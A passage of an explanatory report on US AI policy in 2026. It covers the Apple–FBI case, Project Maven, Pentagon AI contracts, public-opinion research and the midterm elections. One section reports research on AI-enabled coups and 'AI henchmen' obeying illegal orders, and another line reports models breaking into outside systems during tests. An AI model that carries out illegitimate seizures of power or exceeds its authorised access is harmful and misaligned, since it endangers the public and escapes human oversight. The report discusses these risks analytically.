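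- The 1789 Act didn't let a judge conscript a company to create a product that didn't exist. Congress had passed detailed laws on helping the police with wiretaps and had not included this power.
- The work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The result would endanger other customers if it leaked, and other prosecutors would ask for it too.
- Software is a form of speech, so the order violated the First Amendment by making Apple write code it objected to.
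- Conscripting Apple in this way also violated due process.

The government replied that it wanted help with only one phone, that its owner had consented and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld an order under the 1789 Act that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, though that company already had the equipment to do so. On February 29, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple on the Act in a separate case involving drugs.

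The day before the California hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. It withdrew the case on March 28, so no appeals court decided whether a judge can make a company write software. An order making Anthropic retrain Claude would raise a similar question, but under a different statute.

In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that one FBI unit had asked its outside contractors for help only shortly before the government went to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. One contractor was already almost 90% of the way to a solution. A senior FBI official told investigators she was concerned that a colleague had preferred a court victory to a technical fix. Apple's refusal kept the government from getting a precedent it could use against other companies, although the FBI still got into the phone.

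### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use AI to identify objects in drone video, and Google signed a contract to help. Many of its employees learned of the work in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare, and around a dozen resigned. Robert Work, who had started the project as deputy defence secretary, answered that better analysis of the video might save hundreds of soldiers and civilians.

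In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Palantir, a data analysis company, later became the main supplier of Maven's software.

The employees changed Google's behavior for several years, but they didn't stop Maven, and in February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

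### What other AI companies agreed to in 2026

Anthropic looked harder to replace than Google had been. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). But the military was already using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on unclassified systems, and their makers had lifted the models' ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's use.

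OpenAI announced a classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. By May 1, nine weeks later, eight companies had agreed to deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", as DefenseScoop (2026) reports. They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some were still finalising the details.

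These companies may have kept some limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its agreement prohibits domestic mass surveillance and requires "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". The wording OpenAI published supports some of his criticism, because it barred the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. Still, Anthropic's refusal drew attention to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that may have helped OpenAI get some restrictions in writing.

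Employees had less influence than in 2018. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon deal, but both companies went ahead.

Some employees also supported Anthropic in court. Hours after Anthropic sued on March 9, more than 30 people from the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a supporting brief in a personal capacity. They filed another in the D.C. Circuit on March 13. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports nearly 50 signers by late March. The employees argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and hired another company, and that punishing Anthropic would discourage open debate about AI's risks.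 They also wrote that today's systems can't reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting, a judgment that carries some weight because they build competing systems.

### When a refusal is effective

A company's refusal stops the government only if the government can't find another supplier or another method. Only Apple could sign software for an iPhone, but the FBI didn't need signed software once a contractor had found a flaw. Anthropic was the only AI supplier on classified networks, but the Pentagon could bring in others within weeks.

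Replacing a supplier still takes time, as the six-month phase-out for Claude suggests. A developer whose model is well ahead of its rivals can therefore delay the government and perhaps win better terms. This advantage shrinks as competing models catch up.

A joint refusal by all the leading developers would be much more effective than one company's refusal, but an agreement among competitors not to supply a customer could violate antitrust law. Each company also has a reason to take the contract if the others refuse. Microsoft supported Anthropic's request for a pause in March, telling the court that companies would now have to plan for the risk of similar treatment, but in May it was one of the eight companies that signed up with the Pentagon.

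The Pentagon's democratic objection to Anthropic's limits is weaker when rivals can do the work instead, because a company can then refuse without deciding the matter for everyone else. This is reasonable when the government's request is lawful, but one company's refusal offers little protection against an unlawful request if a less careful supplier is willing to help.

### What happens if AI does officials' work

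AI could also replace officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed many other people, including soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep the government running. Any of these people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need only the few people who control the systems. Thousands of copies of one model would also tend to respond to an order more uniformly than thousands of officials would.

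In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes a milder argument that doesn't involve a coup. He argues that AI could give presidents the control over the executive branch that they have had only in theory. Under *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss an agency's head but still can't supervise thousands of employees. AI systems could apply his preferences to every licence application or benefit claim.

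One proposal is to make the AI systems themselves refuse illegal orders or illegitimate uses of power. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter warn of "AI henchmen", agents that obey their users even when the orders are illegal. They propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law, and they think this matters most for agents that exercise government power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to refuse to help, as one of those people might.

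An AI system that follows the law could in some ways be better than human officials, who often carry out illegal orders because they fear for their jobs. The system has no job to lose, and investigators could search its records more easily than an official's memory. In principle, it is also compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use".

Deciding what the law allows is difficult. A president would presumably want the government's models to follow the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions. Katyal lists several of the office's opinions from after September 11, 2001, that the Supreme Court rejected, including one approving military commissions for suspected terrorists. A model that followed these opinions would have helped carry out the policies they approved until the Court ruled. A model that relied on its developer's reading of the law would give a private company influence over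 government decisions. The Pentagon had a similar objection to Claude.

Human officials also resist orders that are legal but unwise, sometimes by working slowly. Law-following AI wouldn't replace that resistance. Supporters of presidential control may consider losing it an improvement, because delay by officials can defeat policies that people voted for. But some surveillance is legal mainly because lawmakers assumed that no government could employ enough people to do it.

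Other critics doubt that automation will soon go far enough to matter. Agencies still need people to testify in court, make arrests and take legal responsibility for decisions. But those people may not be much of a check if each approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day and never sees the whole programme.

An agency could also replace a model that refuses an order with one that complies, and people outside the agency might not find out, whereas Richardson's resignation was on the news the same evening. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that no single official control the government's AI systems. Congress could add a reporting requirement of the kind Katyal favoured, requiring agencies to tell an inspector general whenever a model refused an order as unlawful or someone changed its instructions afterwards.

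## How public opinion reaches policy

Many of the people who can check the president have to win elections, and elected officials chose most of the others. Political scientists have spent decades measuring how closely policy follows public opinion, and they still disagree about how much influence ordinary people have.

### Four routes from opinion to policy

The most obvious route is voting politicians out. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) traces the simplest theory of how this works to Harold Hotelling, Duncan Black and Anthony Downs. In this theory, two parties compete for votes along a single scale. Both end up near the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on each side, because a party that moves away loses voters in the middle to the other party. Real elections cover many issues, and each voter has one vote for all of them. Someone who wants stricter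 AI laws but cares more about prices will probably vote on prices. The weight voters give an issue is called its salience, and it is separate from which side they take.

Politicians also try to guess what voters will punish at the next election. The political scientist V. O. Key called these views "latent" opinion. Most voters may have no opinion today about how a company tests its models, but they would quickly form one after a disaster. This pressure depends on politicians wanting another term. House members face voters every two years. Trump can't be elected president again, so he feels the pressure mainly through members of his party who still have to run.

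Organised groups lobby, sue and mobilise voters between elections, as the coalition against the supersonic airliner did. David Truman argued in the 1950s that even unorganised people have some influence, because officials know they might organise if treated badly enough. Mancur Olson objected that many large groups never form, because each person gains little from joining and gets the benefits without joining. A chip company that stands to lose billions of dollars doesn't have this problem. Gilens and Page found that a typical business group and a typical mass-membership group were about equally influential, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in each dispute.

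Finally, juries and local boards let people decide some matters locally. Jurors have to follow the judge's instructions, but they can apply their community's standards to questions such as whether a company took reasonable care. Local boards can refuse permission for the buildings AI companies need. In March 2025 the elected supervisors of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, ended a rule that had let developers build them in some areas without the board's approval. A developer can go to another county, so local refusals constrain the industry only if they spread, as opposition to nuclear plants did.

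### The public as a thermostat

People who tell a pollster that the government should do more are comparing what they want with what they think it already does. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, expressed this as a formula:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R, the public's relative preference, is how much more or less policy it wants.

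Suppose the strictness of AI regulation is scored from 0 to 100. The median voter prefers 60 and current rules are at 30, so R, the preferred level minus the current one, is 30. Congress then passes a law that raises the rules to 50, and R falls to 10. Demand for more regulation has fallen by two-thirds, although nobody's preferred level has changed. A politician who looked only at the polls might conclude that the public had turned against regulation. If Congress went on to 70, R would be −10 and the public would want some of the rules removed. If a serious accident then raised the preferred level to 85, R would be 15 and people would again want more regulation.

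Wlezien didn't think voters had such numbers in mind, so he tested the idea with surveys that asked whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount. He measured net support as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". Between 1977 and 1991, a 1% rise in the money Congress approved for defence lowered net support for more defence spending by about 2.7 points, after he accounted for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. A 1% rise across five social programmes lowered net support for more social spending by only 0.18 points. People mostly didn't react to changes in an individual social programme's budget, probably because they heard little about it.

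The defence estimate rests on only 15 yearly observations, so its exact size is uncertain, but later research found the same pattern elsewhere. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Stuart Soroka, who has extended the model with Wlezien, gives the Bush tax cuts as another example. He accepts that many people know little about policy, but says the public as a whole often reacts sensibly when policy changes.

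The public's reaction to AI policy would depend on what people believe the government has done. If Congress passed a well-publicised AI law and the president didn't enforce it, as happened with the TikTok law, demand for regulation might fall even though companies were as free as before.

The thermostatic model may also fit AI badly. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the model describes opinion on issues that divide the parties, while opinion on other issues can instead follow a long trend as society's values change. AI doesn't yet divide the parties neatly, as the bipartisan opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws showed.

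### Does policy follow opinion?

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in Americans' policy preferences between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and the match was closest when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that American government is always responsive. One reason for caution is that business groups or wealthy people might have wanted the same policy changes and brought them about.

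Gilens and Page tried to separate these influences using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with a median income and among "affluent" people at the 90th income percentile, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against the change. They checked whether the government adopted it within four years. In the table, a higher number means a stronger link between a group's support and adoption.

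| Whose preferences | Each group considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Median-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The link between median-income citizens' preferences and policy adoption almost disappeared once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups. A proposal's chance of adoption stayed at around 30% whether few or many median-income citizens favoured it. When support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18% to 45%.

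It is hard to tell whether policy follows median-income or affluent Americans, because the two groups usually want the same things. Their answers had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated a world in which median-income citizens had substantial influence, and reported that applying Gilens and Page's method wrongly showed almost no influence in more than 20% of trials. But he had kept only about 5% of his simulated datasets, and these had unusually weak links between median-income citizens' views and policy. Without that filter and another step that shrank the links, the false result appeared in fewer than 1% of trials.

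Bashir's simpler count holds up better. In the 185 cases where the two income groups were on opposite sides, the median-income group got its way 47% of the time. That contradicts Gilens and Page's statement that ordinary citizens "generally lose" such disagreements. But it doesn't prove that the median-income group had influence, because that group was more likely than the affluent to oppose change in these cases, and most proposed changes fail anyway. Gilens makes a similar distinction between getting what you want and causing it in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*.

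Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the practical difference is small. *Reconsidering the Middle* (Enns 2015) examines policies that one income group strongly favoured. Enns calculated that if the middle had got its way on these as often as the affluent did, only about 20 outcomes would have differed between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1% of all the proposals. Those 20 federal policies could still matter a great deal, depending on which ones they are.

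Enns made a more serious criticism in May 2026. Gilens had supported the finding in earlier work by looking only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than 10 points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data vanishes when the parts are combined. Among proposals the affluent liked more than the poor did, those with more support from the poor were more likely to be adopted. The same was true among proposals the affluent liked less. But the proposals the affluent liked more passed more often overall and tended to have less support from the poor, so combining the two sets made the poor's support look irrelevant.

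Enns simulated a government that gave the poor and the affluent equal weight. When used on this simulation, Gilens's method estimated the influence of the poor at about zero and that of the affluent at three times its true value. The method would also imply that policy ignored women, Democrats and independents for two decades.

Simpson's paradox doesn't refute the 2014 study, which used a different method. Enns objects that the study's result depends heavily on how much survey error the two income groups share, which nobody knows. His own corrected method can't settle the matter either, because it wrongly indicated that the poor had influence when he simulated a government that listened only to the affluent.

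The evidence therefore doesn't prove that ordinary citizens have near-zero influence, or that they have equal influence. Enns finds that policy responds to the public as a whole at least as strongly as to business groups, but the public as a whole includes the affluent. Two of Gilens and Page's results are more secure: interest groups have an effect of their own, and policy change is hard to get even with overwhelming public support. Proposals that 80% of the public favoured became policy only about 43% of the time. *When do the rich win* attributes most of the inequality it finds to blocking policy changes, which the separation of powers makes easier.

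None of these studies measures the influence of the very rich. The "affluent" household in Gilens and Page's data earned about $146,000 a year, roughly what two schoolteachers might earn together. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, Gelman (2026) told Enns it was hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the top. Enns agreed, but said that a study of the 90th percentile can't show whether it does. The founders and investors who finance political campaigns over AI are much closer to the top than the households in these studies.

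### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that business is most likely to get its way on issues few voters follow. The book examines the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules determine who controls large companies, but few voters pay attention to them. Politicians had little to gain from learning the details, so they relied on managers' expertise and often left the drafting to committees on which business was well represented. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Executive pay was different because it angered voters, so politicians could gain by opposing business.

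Other research finds that salience matters. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018), a study of state health and immigration policy, found that states were more likely to match policy to public opinion when the majority was lopsided. Gilens and Page probably missed much of quiet politics because pollsters rarely ask about obscure tax breaks or technical standards, so their data may understate what business gets.

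Much AI policy is quiet in Culpepper's sense. Few voters will have an opinion on how to measure computing power for chip licences, and officials need companies' help to understand the issue. But security officials have their own expertise and access, so business doesn't necessarily win when the public isn't paying attention.

Companies and officials can also bring a dispute to public attention. Contract terms for military software rarely make the news, but Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about theirs in public, which made it harder for either side to back down.

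### When a crisis turns opinion into a licence

Public opinion can also encourage a president to use more power. In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller described the rally effect, in which presidents gain popularity after sudden, dramatic international events that directly involve the United States. In Gallup's polls, approval of George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, to 86% within days and 90% later that month.

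One explanation is patriotism. Another is that opposition politicians stop criticising the president, so the public hears mostly support. Both make it riskier for a member of Congress to object. The Senate passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, by 98–1 about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Fear of losing the next election, which normally restrains politicians, discouraged them from checking the president.

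A threat can also change what people want from policy, apart from what they think of the president. In Wlezien's data, a 10-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union raised net support for more defence spending by about 6.6 points that year.

Many crises produce only a small rally in public support for the president, and even large rallies fade. George H. W. Bush had 89% approval after the Gulf War in early 1991 and lost the election the next year. Congress stopped funding the Total Information Awareness surveillance program two years after the 2001 attacks. But laws passed during a rally can long outlast it because they are hard to repeal.

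### What these findings predict for AI

Polls generally find that most Americans want more regulation of AI. If the research is right, public support alone won't produce that regulation. The table lists more specific predictions and the evidence that would count against each.

| Prediction for AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Demand for regulation rises when the government visibly loosens its rules and falls after a well-publicised new law | Demand keeps rising after a major law, without an accident or a leap in AI abilities to explain it |
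| AI costs politicians votes only when voters rank it among their main concerns | Candidates lose votes over AI while few voters consider it important |
| Opinion affects data centres and children's chatbots more than chip thresholds or testing standards | Officials follow the public on technical rules that few people have heard of |
| The public blocks unpopular AI policies more easily than it obtains new federal laws | Congress passes a strong AI law over united industry opposition, mainly because voters want it |
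| An AI attack blamed on a foreign government raises approval of the president and support for emergency powers for a while | Voters blame the president and want Congress to limit those powers |

The first prediction is the hardest to test because there is no agreed measure of how strict AI policy is, whereas defence policy can be measured by its annual budget. AI is also improving quickly, so the level of regulation people prefer may rise while Congress is still debating a law. In the earlier example, if the law raised the level of regulation from 30 to 50 while the preferred level rose from 60 to 80, demand for more regulation would stay at 30. A poll would show no change, even though the public had responded to the law as Wlezien's model predicts.

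## American opinion on AI and the elections of 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the government to regulate it more. On November 3, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and voters in dozens of towns and counties restricted data centres. Opposition to data centres clearly decided the local votes, but it is much harder to show that opinion about AI affected who won Congress.

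### Concern, regulation and trust

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. NORC recruits its panel at random and put the margin of error at 2.9 points, so chance can't explain the gap between 64% and 8%.

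Americans were wary of AI well before that. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned.

Support for regulation is just as broad. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. Navigator is a Democratic-aligned polling project, but *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports the same majority view in a less partisan University of Southern California survey, which also found distrust of big technology companies in both parties.

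People who want regulation have little confidence in anyone who might provide it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Navigator found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and industry. That preference fits the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, which would use outside evaluators, better than the SAFE AI Act, under which government staff would evaluate models.

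The parties differ more over the aims of regulation, particularly limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults considered human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. Trump cites China as his reason for opposing a slowdown, so his main argument has less support than a slowdown does.

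Surveys on state AI laws often come from groups with a position on them. In a 2025 YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed federal pre-emption, about three times as many voters opposed stopping states from regulating AI as supported it. It is believable that opponents outnumber supporters, given how many Americans want more regulation of any kind, but few people have probably thought much about which level of government should regulate AI.

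### How wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. Including the industry's usual objection makes this a better question than one that mentions no drawback, but most Americans may welcome slower development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A question that mentioned losing a military advantage to China would be a harder test of support for safety standards.

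Opinion on military AI seems particularly sensitive to the context a survey provides. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when he told them that other countries were developing them too. The Pentagon and Anthropic could each have commissioned an honest poll on their dispute and got favorable results by giving respondents different context.

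Question wording affects answers most when pollsters ask how much AI matters to voters. In October, a New York Times/Siena poll asked people to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, which tied for 19th, while 22% named the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In November, NBC's exit poll asked voters how much AI and data centres had affected their decision, and 56% called them a crucial or major factor (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*).

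| What pollsters asked | Answers about AI |
|---|---|
| The most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words (New York Times/Siena, October) | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| The most important problem facing the country (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 3% picked AI |
| How much AI and data centres affected your vote (NBC exit poll, November) | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

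The New York Times/Siena question allowed one answer per person and gave no prompts, whereas the exit poll mentioned AI and let voters call any number of issues crucial. Even more voters called government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war crucial, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The 56% therefore probably means that most voters considered AI relevant once reminded of it. It does not show that a majority voted on AI.

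AI's rank among other issues can overstate its importance to voters. Hashim and colleagues point out that AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states. But even in that poll, fewer than 1% of respondents named AI, so its rank mostly reflects how few people named the other three issues.

Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of pro-regulation political committees, argues that a small group of intense voters can be enough to influence politicians. Gun control and abortion have rarely been top issues for most voters, yet politicians worry about the people who vote only on those issues. AI voters could plausibly have the same effect, but gun owners and abortion opponents spent decades building organisations that could deliver votes. A fraction of a percent of voters could decide only very close races, and only if they mostly voted the same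 way.

### The resignations and incidents of autumn 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

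In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after these warnings, 73% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when they had to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March.

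This suggests that the incidents gave people more reason to think about AI but changed few minds about whether it was good for them. Navigator also found that a growing share of Americans wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, although they still put inflation and the economy first.

Support for more regulation rose six points in Navigator's surveys between December 2025 and October 2026. The thermostat model would predict a rise after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. But the same period included the incidents, rapid improvement in AI and a long fight over data centres, so the rise can't confirm the model.

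### What the AI committees spent

Much of the money in the AI campaign passed through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money doesn't go to elections.

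Estimates of total spending differ. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, uses a tracker that put it at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage uses another, which put it at $72.3 million as of November 6, with more from committees favouring more regulation ($44.4 million) than from those favouring light regulation ($27.9 million). Neither total includes the final federal reports, which were due on December 3.

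The networks spent most heavily on a June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier models, was seeking the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters there didn't reject AI regulation. But Leading the Future showed other state legislators that they might face millions of dollars of advertising if they wrote an AI law.

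| Race | Support from the AI networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First for Bores; Leading the Future against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Two committees linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st, House | Leading the Future, $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
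| Florida 25th, House | Leading the Future, $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First, $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews used the AI super PAC money against her opponent, Graham, by calling her "Data Center Darline" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That may have hurt Graham, but most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races also lost. In Florida, the pro-regulation network outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one, but the Republican it backed still lost. The candidates' party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI debate paid for their advertisements.

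Hashim (2026) says in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the pro-regulation committees "won big". This is true of some of the smaller ones. Tomorrow Together won all six of the races it entered, and Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates, all of whom lost. But Public First lost in New York and Florida, and a perfect record in six races isn't strong evidence in a year with such a large national swing.

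A committee can also improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. In late October, its network had $34 million but had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the AI committees had realised how unpopular the technology was. That is probably part of the reason, but giving to likely winners is also a cheap way to gain access to future members of Congress. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

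### Did AI change votes for Congress?

Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats, according to the Associated Press count reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

The economy can explain most of the election results without AI. Voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about economic issues and preferred Democrats on nearly every subject except immigration (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). CBS News (2026) also found that the economic issues that helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026. The president's party usually loses House seats in midterm elections as well.

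How candidates campaigned is better evidence that AI mattered. The Democratic committee for House campaigns mentioned AI or data centres in its public guidance on what advertisers should say in almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. On the Republican side, a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

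Campaigns have a strong incentive to find out what persuades voters, so their choices are some evidence of what does. But campaigns can be wrong or copy each other. Many of the advertisements tied AI to electricity bills, jobs or corruption, so it is hard to tell whether voters who responded were voting on AI.

Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The group has a reason to promote that result, and voters who had just chosen a Democrat were likely to prefer the party on most issues. Still, Democrats had led by only two points in September when AP-NORC asked about AI generally. The polls covered different people and aren't strictly comparable, but data centres may have been a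 better issue for Democrats than AI was. Comparing similar districts with and without a proposed data centre would be more informative than any of these polls.

Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states have attracted many data centres. These Democrats might have won on the national swing alone, but as governors they can now act on their promises.

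### Local votes against data centres

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November, 40 of them against the industry. The measures, which Gage counts in ten states, included moratoriums, bans and limits on tax breaks. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into their city's charter, and that those in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large data centre companies that seek tax breaks.

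Residents tend to organise a ballot measure where opposition is already strong, so these results don't mean that 40 of every 41 American towns would vote the same way. But the opposition extends beyond those towns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed having data centres built in their community.

The ballot measures added to several years of local disputes. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that opposition had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025. It estimated that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion worth in the next three months. These sums use the announced value of each project. Developers may still build the delayed projects, and some would have had financing or electricity problems even without local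 opposition.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centres and to make federal land available for them. But most projects are on private land, where local governments control zoning, and state regulators oversee the utilities that supply the power. Under the anti-commandeering rule, the federal government can't order a county board to approve a data centre.

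Congress could override local decisions. In 1996 it limited the power of local governments to keep out mobile phone towers, partly by forbidding them to reject a tower over fears about its radio emissions. To pass a similar law for data centres, members of Congress would have to vote to put unpopular buildings near their own constituents, which few seem likely to do after November's results.

One ban on data centres may only move a project to another county, but many bans at once are more serious because only a limited number of places have spare land, water and electricity. On November 4 Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity.

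Local opposition constrains the government's policy of building data centres quickly more than almost any court has. A town can refuse a data centre, but it has no say in what data centres are used for, or in decisions such as whether the Pentagon uses Claude or Nvidia sells chips to China.

### Policy changes that followed public pressure

The White House and members of Congress moved towards tighter control of AI during the year after Trump's order on state laws. Public pressure could explain several of the changes, but all of them have more than one plausible explanation.

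| Change | Reason to credit public pressure | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025: Trump tells advisers not to recommend pre-empting state laws on child safety or data centres | Both subjects had produced strong local campaigns, and the Senate had voted 99–1 against a broader moratorium | He needed Republican votes in Congress; local governments have long controlled land use |
| January 2026: Trump says technology companies should pay for the power their data centres need | Voters were angry about electricity bills | The statement cost the government nothing; companies also wanted to calm local disputes |
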